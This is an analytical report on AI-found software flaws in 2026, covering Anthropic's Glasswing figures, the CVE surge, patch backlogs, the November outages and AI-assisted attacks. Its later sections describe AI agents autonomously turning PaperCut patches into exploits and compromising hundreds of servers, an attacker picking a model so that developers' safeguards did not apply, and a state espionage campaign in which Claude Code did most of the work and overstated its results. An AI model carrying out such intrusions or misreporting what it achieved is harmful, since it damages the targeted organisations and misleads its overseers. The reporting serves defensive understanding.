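The maintainers of the software agreed with the model even less often about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Among findings that both sides had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though they may also prefer a milder rating for their own work. Both checks suggest that any count of severe flaws based on the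 model's own ratings should be cut by about 40%.

The totals have kept growing. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 "candidates", and outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis the model produces, before anyone has checked it.

Other large companies run similar programmes. Google has Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which writes fixes, according to the website ClawdBytes (2026). CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* names Microsoft's MDASH as another such system. OpenAI has an effort called Daybreak and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The security company Palo Alto Networks tried models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that in under three weeks the models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing,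 in which hired experts try to break in.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release for July. That fits the general picture, but the figure alone doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found.

### Growth between model generations

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who writes the blog Schneier on Security, thought journalists had accepted Anthropic's account too easily. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities better than other models. He also found "something fishy" in the figures because so few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. One reader, Chris Drake, replied that without those details Schneier could not know the claim was false either.

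Three days later the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence that partly supports each side. The review treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was modestly better still.

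Epoch AI knew of no test for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models, so it looked at cases such as curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's developers had already searched its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model reported five findings: one low-severity vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

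AISLE, a start-up, also claims that small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. This is weaker evidence than the curl case, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

Anthropic's own comparison fits Epoch AI's reading fairly well, because Mythos Preview caused more crashes than older models but improved more in what it could do with a flaw. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, at least twice as many as either older model. It also reached the top level, where the attacker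 takes full control of what the program does, ten times, while the older models never did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the model still could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. These tests measure break-ins, so they don't show how much better the model is at searching unfamiliar code.

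Anthropic partly addresses Schneier's complaint about secrecy by publishing a digital fingerprint of each report it holds back, so that outsiders can later confirm that the report existed and has not changed. It attributed the shortage of patches to maintainers' limited time and the 90 days they normally get before details become public. But Garrity compared Anthropic's public lists and found that they did not match, with 70 CVEs in one and 82 in another.

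By November, Schneier no longer doubted the scale of the surge. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) quoted an estimate that 3% of all "critical" flaws ever recorded had become known in the previous month, and added, "It is a new world out there." This is consistent with the earlier objection, which was to one company's claim to be ahead of the others.

### The CVE record

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained between 48,000 and 50,000 entries in 2025, by different counts. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, and that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning.

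Forecasters either did not expect this or considered it only an outside possibility. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published its forecast for 2026 in February. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the median forecast as 59,427 CVEs and the 90% range as 30,012 to 117,673. The actual figure fell inside that range, but the top of the range is almost four times the bottom, so a miss was unlikely. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that FIRST also called totals of 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible".

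In June FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000, but by mid-November the actual count was already about 50% higher. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), by a member of FIRST's forecasting team, shows why the estimate was too low. Gamblin projected forward from the counts up to the end of April, when Glasswing was three weeks old, and assumed that entries would keep arriving in the same way.

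Gamblin's analysis also contains the widely repeated figure that entries were running 46% above forecast. That figure uses a baseline of 43,757 entries for the year, which is below the 2025 total and well below FIRST's published median. If entries were spread evenly over the year, the median would imply about 19,500 by the end of April. The actual number was 20,293, only 4% more.

Most of the increase in those four months came from changes in record-keeping. GitHub, where many developers store their code, issued 4,313 CVE numbers, up from 785 a year earlier, largely because it was assigning numbers to flaws it had already listed under its own system. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that nobody else has claimed, went from issuing 26 to 837. Gamblin put the share of listed flaws that AI had discovered at less than 1%. The true share could have been higher, since people who find a flaw with an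 AI tool don't have to mention it.

Disclosures accelerated after April. Google counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for The Record. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had 57,883 entries for the first eight months. If its count is comparable with CVE.ICU's, about 40,000 more followed in the next ten or eleven weeks, or about 16,000 a month.

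GitHub's old records cannot explain all of the increase. Epoch AI counted only CVEs from 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and the Linux project, which leaves out GitHub's entries for other people's software. In June these organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in any month before Mythos Preview's announcement. Some of the jump probably reflects extra effort and money, since Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. This funding matters when comparing models, but it matters less when measuring AI's effect on the CVE catalogue, because the companies spent it on AI searches.

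Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching accounted for "a majority of what we're seeing". This is one expert's judgement, and the catalogue cannot confirm or refute it. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, but the credits record who reported a flaw and often not how they found it. On the available evidence, changes in reporting explain most of the rise up to April, and AI probably explains most of the rise since then.

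A CVE total is a poor count of flaws. GitHub's project added entries for flaws that people already knew about, and Mozilla grouped 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers.

### A flaw in cryptographic software

Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit for it. According to Anthropic, the exploit would let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. A visitor to a fake bank site would then see nothing wrong. wolfSSL now has a patch, but the devices that use it still need the update.

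### Whether more known flaws mean more danger

Most of the flaws behind the CVE surge were in software that people were already using, and some had been there for decades before anyone reported them. A doubled catalogue therefore does not mean that software became twice as bad. Gamblin makes this point about the early months of 2026, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeats FIRST's similar point that more vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk.

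Discovering a flaw changes who knows about it, and whether that makes users safer depends on how many of them install the patch. Suppose 1,000 companies use a program with a hidden flaw, and attackers have a 2% chance of finding it within a year. On average, 20 companies are exposed that year. Then suppose a researcher finds the flaw and the maintainer publishes a patch, which 900 companies install at once. The announcement raises the chance that attackers build an exploit to 30%. With 100 companies still unpatched, an average of 30 are exposed, which is more than without the discovery. If 950 companies had installed the patch, the average would have been 15.

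AI also makes it riskier to leave a hidden flaw unpatched. If attackers with good models have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, leaving it alone exposes an average of 100 companies, and publishing the patch is the better choice in both cases. There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

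Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) presents the argument by FIRST's forecasters that the burden on defenders has stayed flat because attackers use only a small and steady share of flaws. But if the share is steady, the number of flaws attackers use grows with the total. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, which would be roughly 670 flaws out of 48,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. The burden stays flat only if the extra entries are less dangerous than the old ones. That was plausible for GitHub's backlog, but it is less so for flaws that AI finds. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported for SecurityWeek that Google's analysts found these flaws more likely to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine over a network. Part of that difference may arise because researchers with limited budgets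 search the most exposed software first.

Early in 2026, an AI agent from the firm Hacktron AI, working without human help, found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a company that sells tools for controlling access to computers. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week.

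## Repairing the flaws that AI finds

In 2026, AI models found flaws in open-source software much faster than its maintainers repaired them. A team that receives reports of 20 flaws a day and fixes 5 would have a backlog of 1,500 after 100 days. Better tools for finding flaws will add to the backlog unless maintainers also repair them faster.

### The stages of repair

After a model finds a flaw, somebody has to check it, report it, write a fix, test the fix, release it and install it. AI has sped up some of these steps much more than others.

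Checking a flaw means reproducing it and deciding whether it is real and how serious it is. Models do some of this, but in Anthropic's open-source programme people at six outside security firms make the final check and write the reports. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Sending a report takes little effort, though Anthropic's staff consider how many reports a maintainer already has before they send more.

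AI helps more with writing the fix. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many of the companies with early access to Mythos Preview now use it to write patches. Someone who knows the program still has to decide whether each patch is right. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press, 2026).

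Computers can run thousands of tests on a patch in minutes, but those tests cover only what somebody thought to check. A bank's systems may depend on a component in ways that nobody has written down. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages*, quotes Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, who warns that a model can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break.

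The maintainer then has to prepare the fix for every version still in use, as the developers of Next.js did for seven release lines after the React2Shell vulnerability. Phones and browsers usually install updates automatically, but hospital and bank staff often have to schedule downtime to update a server, and they need a way to restore the previous version if the update fails.

The slowest stage limits how many flaws get repaired. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws a day, reviewers can check 40 and maintainers can fix 5. Doubling the number of reviewers would add another 40 checked flaws a day to the maintainers' backlog, but the maintainers would still fix only 5.

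### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

Anthropic publishes running totals for its searches of open-source software, so outsiders can measure at least this queue. The table compares the totals it gave on 22 May with those for 2 November, 164 days later.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates (mostly unchecked) | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
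| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reported flaws without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

Maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and released about 3 patches a day, so the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 outstanding flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The true reporting rate was higher than 21 a day, because in November Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates and removed them from its total, along with some reports it had withdrawn. The patching rate did not improve as the programme went on. Anthropic had counted 421 patches by late August, according to Garrity, which works out at about 3.4 a day up to then and 3.1 a day afterwards.

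Findings also wait in queues before they reach maintainers. By 2 November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers had gone through these firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. For more than 60% of the reports, maintainers therefore had to weed out false alarms as well as write the fixes.

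That leaves about 4,100 confirmed findings that had not reached maintainers through the firms. Some were already known, and Anthropic may have sent others directly, but it acknowledges holding back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. At least 28,000 more candidates had neither gone through outside review nor been sent directly to a maintainer.

### Why patch counts lag

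The patch count is low partly because many of the flaws that Anthropic reported in September and October were still within the usual 90-day window. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November because maintainers had had more time to act on the early reports. The count also leaves out patches that Anthropic does not know about and those that maintainers made before receiving its report.

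Timing cannot explain everything, though. By November, maintainers had had at least 164 days to fix the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 (61%) would still have been unpatched. The real number may be somewhat lower, since Anthropic later struck out duplicates and withdrew some findings. But many maintainers evidently take much longer than 90 days or have decided not to fix the flaw at all.

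The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched once its maintainer releases a fix, which Anthropic notes does not guarantee wide installation. Many computers could still be running the faulty code, even for the 629 flaws listed as patched.

### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined Anthropic's figures in late August, when the models had produced 26,153 findings. Garrity could find only 202 fixed flaws (0.8% of all findings), across 113 projects, in the public ledger where Anthropic lists individual reports. Anthropic reported 421 patches on its dashboard. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly.

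The 0.8% figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because it counts flaws that maintainers had not been told about and so could not fix. It is a fair measure of how little of Anthropic's searching had yet made anyone safer, but the 12% in November is a better measure of how maintainers respond to reports.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence against the claim, since Anthropic withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known or if someone edits the details, which creates a new entry. In both cases the flaw may be real. But Garrity was right to be suspicious of duplicates, as Anthropic's correction in November showed. A maintainer who receives two reports of the same flaw has to read both to discover that they match.

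A long queue of unrepaired flaws does less harm if maintainers repair the worst ones first. Suppose 21 reports arrive each day, 2 of them describe dangerous flaws, and maintainers can fix 3. If they can tell which 2 are dangerous, they fix both every day, and only minor flaws pile up. If they choose at random, they fix about 2 dangerous flaws a week, and the number left unrepaired grows by about 12 a week.

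The model rated most findings high or critical, so its severity ratings are little help in deciding what to do first. Garrity complained that the ledger also omits the individual scores behind each rating, so maintainers and outsiders cannot see where the model went wrong.

### The load on maintainers, databases and large firms

By November Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects, up from 281 in May, and the average had risen from fewer than six reports per project to more than seven. Maintainers had not answered 29% of the reports. Anthropic links the response rate to the higher volume of security reports that maintainers now receive. Those reports also come from sources other than Anthropic, and many of the maintainers who receive them are volunteers, like those who look after Log4j.

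As early as June, Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching as the new bottleneck in cybersecurity, and promised to move its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them. In the same announcement, it extended access to about 150 more organisations, adding to the original 50 or so. This need not lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws, because many of the new partners maintain their own software and can fix what they find. A company with paid engineers, its own test systems and a model that drafts patches is much better placed to fix flaws than a volunteer who receives seven reports from a stranger.

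The US National Vulnerability Database also has a backlog. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs it, adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, and many organisations use this information to decide what to patch. NIST fell badly behind in early 2024, well before the surge in flaws found with AI. With twice as many entries arriving in 2026, its analysts would have to work twice as fast to keep the backlog from growing, or leave more entries without this information.

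The surge in discovered flaws leaves companies that use software with many updates to install. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of a "patch wave", in which many security updates arrive close together. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Microsoft's previous record, set in July, was 622.

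Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, as Forlini reports from CNBC. Few organisations could do the same. A local hospital that runs some of the same software has to install some of the same patches, perhaps with only a handful of people.

Installing patches faster can cause more outages, since any change to working software can break it. Suppose one fix in 1,000 causes an outage at a bank. With 170 fixes a month, the bank would have an outage about every six months, and with 1,400 it would have 1.4 a month. If its staff also tested less to keep up, and the chance of a bad fix doubled, it would have 2.8 a month. The rates are invented, but they show how AI could worsen a shortage of testers.

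Waiting is also risky, because attackers can study the same patches. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit that promotes online safety, told Forlini that staff therefore do not always have time to test every update fully. Steinhauer compares the disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is annoying but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as owners repair the underlying problems. That can happen only if owners remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

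Urgent repairs came close together in autumn 2026. In October AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and owners came under pressure to update at once. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP work caused limited outages and delays. In mid-November the start-up Calif said it had used AI to help uncover a flaw in Java, another widely used language. Oracle, which owns Java, released a patch, and US authorities urged organisations to install it immediately.

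### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple had major outages. Government officials and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack. The Trump administration also said there was no indication that the outages were connected, but the organisations could still have had separate outages for the same reason, such as having too many patches to install.

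Two sets of claims blamed rushed patches for outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the NSA outage and to the "banking outages". The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress much the same. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people familiar with the conversations, according to Stanciuc, who had not independently verified the report. *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It's Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026) repeats a congressional official's remark that organisations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for".

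Nikesh Arora, the head of Palo Alto Networks, also blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages, but did not say which ones. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and has a commercial interest in the subject.

#### The NSA

The link to patching is best supported for the NSA, whose internal network for classified communications went down on 17 November. The agency attributed the failure only to "scheduled routine maintenance". The same day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to come back up after the patching that followed October's PHP alert.

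CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who gave the same account as Clayton. A person familiar with the situation also confirmed it to Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, and added that the agency's national security work was continuing. Managers staggered staff arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the recovering network. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

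Matishak wrote that it remained unknown whether AI found the flaw that the NSA was patching. But AI helped find the PHP flaws behind October's alert, and Clayton tied the outage to the patching that followed the alert. Unless the agency was installing an unrelated PHP fix, the outage was a side effect of repairing flaws that AI had helped find.

#### JPMorgan Chase

On 16 November, Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and some payments to and from other banks were slow. A spokesman blamed a "software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said the problem was "not cyber-related" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*).

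The bank's explanation and the claims from Washington could both be true. A security patch can contain a bug or expose an old one, and a spokesman who calls an outage "not cyber-related" may only mean that nobody attacked the bank. Warner's office has also probably heard from people with direct knowledge. But the evidence for a patch is second-hand, the bank has not publicly confirmed it, and nobody has named the patch or the flaw, so a link to AI-found flaws is plausible but unproven.

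There may also have been fewer separate outages than the phrase "banking outages" suggests. Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo as having had outages that week as well, but Bussewitz and Sweet reported that Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services were working, and that the trouble at other banks seemed to involve transactions with Chase. One outage at a large bank can look like several when its customers and trading partners all report problems.

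#### Apple

Apple said an internal update had caused its outage on 17 November, which affected the App Store, Apple Music and other services. It gave no sign that the update was a security patch, and it added nothing when Grantham-Philips and colleagues asked the companies for more detail the next day. There is no direct evidence linking the outage to flaws found by AI.

#### Microsoft

A hidden defect in Windows caused the failure that disrupted email, Teams and other services on 12 November, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November. The defect affected only the configuration used by the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's email service. Planned maintenance had taken some of these servers out of use, traffic from Teams had moved onto the rest, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have handled this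 load, but the defect made them stop responding.

Microsoft traced the defect to a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. It said that AI and AI agents had not caused the outage, but it did not immediately explain what the fix was for and did not respond to the Associated Press' request for more details. Nothing in Microsoft's explanation indicates that the fix was a security patch, though it could have been, even one for a flaw that AI had found. The defect also went unnoticed for months, so it is poor evidence of a last-minute rush in November.

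#### The Federal Aviation Administration

On Friday 13 November a network failure led the US government to halt takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,500 cancelled flights but cautioned that the halt did not directly cause all of them.

*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed the FAA's ageing network, and 17 of its 22 main control centres for high-altitude traffic became unstable. Investigators' early findings pointed to radar equipment in Texas and a radio facility in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router, a device that directs data through a network. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites.

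The parties disagree about who was at fault. On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. It had asked a router manufacturer for new software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the routers where the FAA says the flood began, replied that its device had worked exactly as the installer configured it. The company also denied being the manufacturer that L3Harris had asked for new software, according to Burke (2026) in *L3Harris Technologies*.

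On 1 December Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House committee that installing a new router on a flawed fibre line had caused November's national ground stop (Associated Press, 2026, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*). Chappell (2026) reports in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* that, according to Bedford's testimony, a contractor accidentally set off the failure while trying to solve a network problem.

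These explanations differ over who was to blame, but all concern the replacement of old communications equipment, and none involves a security patch. They are evidence against Warner's broader statement of 17 November that there was "good reason to believe" the disruptions came from efforts to make systems safer. The FAA's network also failed in a similar way in 2009, long before AI could find software flaws. That outage delayed 820 flights, and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from Harris, now part of L3Harris, had set up incorrectly.

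## Attacks that use AI

Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw is. AI now does much of the work of turning that information into break-ins, and in at least one 2026 campaign it carried out most of an attack on hundreds of organisations. Yet the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit rose only slightly in the first half of that year, while the number of published flaws rose steeply.

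### What AI makes cheaper

An attacker who compares a program's code before and after a patch still has to work out why the old lines were dangerous, how an outsider could reach them and what input would trigger the mistake. Language models are good at this for the same reasons they are good at finding flaws.

The attacker then has to find machines to attack. Commercial services already scan the internet and record which software is running at each address, but their lists include duplicates, dead addresses and patched machines. A model can do the tedious work of sorting through these lists, and can also guess who owns a machine and whether the owner is worth attacking.

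Every network is set up differently, so an ordinary attack script stops when it runs into something its writer did not foresee, and a person has to find out why. An AI agent can read the error message, change the script and try again.

AI saves attackers the most time when there are many victims. Suppose each break-in needs half an hour of a skilled person's time after the script has run. Five hundred victims would take one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, and by then many would have installed the patch. Copies of an AI agent could work on all of them the same day.

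AI saves less on the rest of the crime. A thief still has to turn access into money and avoid arrest.

### The PaperCut campaign

Schools and companies use PaperCut software to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker published patches for two flaws that together let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server without logging in. Four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, set AI agents to work on the flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that uses a network of decoy machines to watch attackers, had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since July and reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

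The agents started in an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August. They downloaded PaperCut's announcement and copies of the program from before and after the patch, and 70 minutes later they were comparing the copies and developing exploits. At 16:04 they stopped to ask the attacker for permission to continue. At 16:09 a scanning program they had written identified 462 machines that looked vulnerable. They also built a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server and eight invented users. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, they ran code on a real server in Australia, and by 21:00 they had full control of that organisation's network.

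The main attack began at 08:30 the next morning. Hundreds of agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries, and GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations that ran them. Nearly half of the servers were in education, probably because schools and universities are PaperCut's main customers.

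The four hours are more remarkable than the 26 seconds. An attacker with a working exploit and a list of addresses can use an ordinary script to attack many of them at once, as criminals did long before language models existed. AI took this attacker from a published patch to a working exploit in an afternoon, and then kept the campaign going when things went wrong.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* draws on files the attacker left open to the internet to describe the second part. The agents kept notes on what they had finished, what had failed and what to try next, so a later session could continue the work. Their software could handle 200 targets at a time and retry failures up to 100 times. One summary sorted 291 failed targets by cause, which let the agents treat each group differently on the next attempt. Blackpoint found the techniques familiar and concluded that AI's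 main effect was to reduce the human effort needed.

People sometimes stepped in, but GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks were autonomous (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*). The evidence for AI's role is unusually good because two firms examined the attacker's own systems or files. The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, run through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so the limits that American developers put on their own models did not stop them.

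### From break-in to full control

An attacker who can run code on a print server does not yet control the organisation. For that, the attacker usually needs the rights of a domain administrator, who can create and change any account on a Windows network. GreyNoise recorded how far the agents got:

| Stage reached | Number of servers |
|---|---|
| Ran code on the server | 440 |
| Collected credentials | 280 |
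| Collected secrets of the operating system or network | 147 |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 |

Only 2.7% of break-ins led to full control, but the attacker did not follow up on every break-in, so this figure is not the agents' success rate. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days to the attacker's inaction. In the 12 networks that were taken over, full control came between 5 and 144 minutes after the first break-in, including seven minutes at one American high school. A more attentive attacker might have taken over many more networks.

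All 12 cases depended on older weaknesses. Some print servers held an administrator's credentials in memory, where the agents could collect them. Some owners had never patched two Windows flaws catalogued in 2021. In other networks, PaperCut ran on the machine that manages everyone's accounts, or under an account with full rights over the network, so the first break-in gave the attacker full control. GreyNoise does not report how many of the 12 cases involved each weakness.

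The campaign fits the compounding claim fairly well. AI increased the number of break-ins in the first days after the patch, and each owner's old mistakes determined how much damage a break-in could do. The size of the compounding effect is unknown, because nobody knows how many of these networks the same attacker would have reached without AI. GreyNoise notes that earlier attackers also broke into PaperCut servers and extorted some of the owners, but it does not know whether this attacker planned to steal data, lock files or sell the access.

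Ordinary defences worked where owners had them. Anyone who installed the patch within four days was safe from these exploits, though organisations typically take weeks. One target was protected by a Cloudflare firewall, which blocked the attack by filtering web requests before they reached the server. Limits on what a program may do also helped. Blackpoint's summary includes 60 servers where the agents could run code but failed to create an administrator account. Windows denied access on 19 of them, and at least 17 could not reach the system that manages the network's accounts. GreyNoise probably counts many of these servers among the 440, but a break-in confined to one machine does much less harm than one that spreads across the network.

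The attacker also had trouble controlling the agents. They had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised servers in those countries, nine of them in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise has not worked out why.

Basic precautions also limited an earlier campaign, in which a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. Amazon found that the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond straightforward automated attacks, according to The Record. The attacker repeatedly gave up when systems were patched, and described some targets in notes as too well protected.

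### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its tool for running coding agents, for espionage. By Anthropic's account, the group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made a few important decisions in each attack. Anthropic also said that the model's reports sometimes overstated its results, for instance by listing credentials that did not work.

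Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) explains why independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account of the campaign. Anthropic had detected the campaign only by monitoring the use of its own model, and it published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that let others look for the same attacker.

That monitoring provides good evidence of what the model did but little of what happened inside the victims' networks. The evidence that spies used Claude is therefore fairly strong. The estimate of how much of the work it did depends on Anthropic's judgement, and outsiders have little basis for assessing the damage.

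A criminal case that began a few weeks later is better documented. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used a similar arrangement of AI tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and investigators recovered forensic evidence of the attack. Check Point contrasts this case with the espionage campaign, which observers in November had seen as a state's experiment.

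### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP patches of 21 October, which came before the NSA outage, fixed two flaws that let an outsider run code on a web server without an account. CJ Moses, writing for Amazon, reports that the company's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, while the people who knew about them were still keeping them secret. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. Amazon could not determine whether the attempt would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).

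Either the details had leaked or somebody else had found the same flaws. Independent discovery becomes more likely as more people search the same code with similar models, but Amazon's recording cannot show which explanation is right. A decoy captures the request but not how the sender wrote it, so it usually cannot show whether AI helped.

There is much better evidence that AI helped the researchers. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that Wiz, a security company that took part in the disclosure, said the latest models had made it substantially easier to build an exploit from this decade-old bug. Attackers with similar models could presumably have done the same. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) describes attacks on "AI-discovered weaknesses", but that phrase refers to who found the flaws and isn't evidence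 of how the attackers worked.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. By the next day the attempts numbered in the millions, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). Millions of attempts can produce very few break-ins, since a single program can repeatedly try every address it finds. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says the attackers had "limited success".

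A week after the patches, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that every attacker probably now uses AI "in some capacity". If he is right, AI very likely played some part in these break-ins, but it would also be nearly impossible to find a comparison group of attackers who don't use AI.

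### Automated attacks in autumn 2026

In October and November, several organisations observed AI agents carrying out attacks. Moses reports that between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoys captured requests from criminal campaigns that contained the agents' working memory. There is no doubt that AI took part in those cases.

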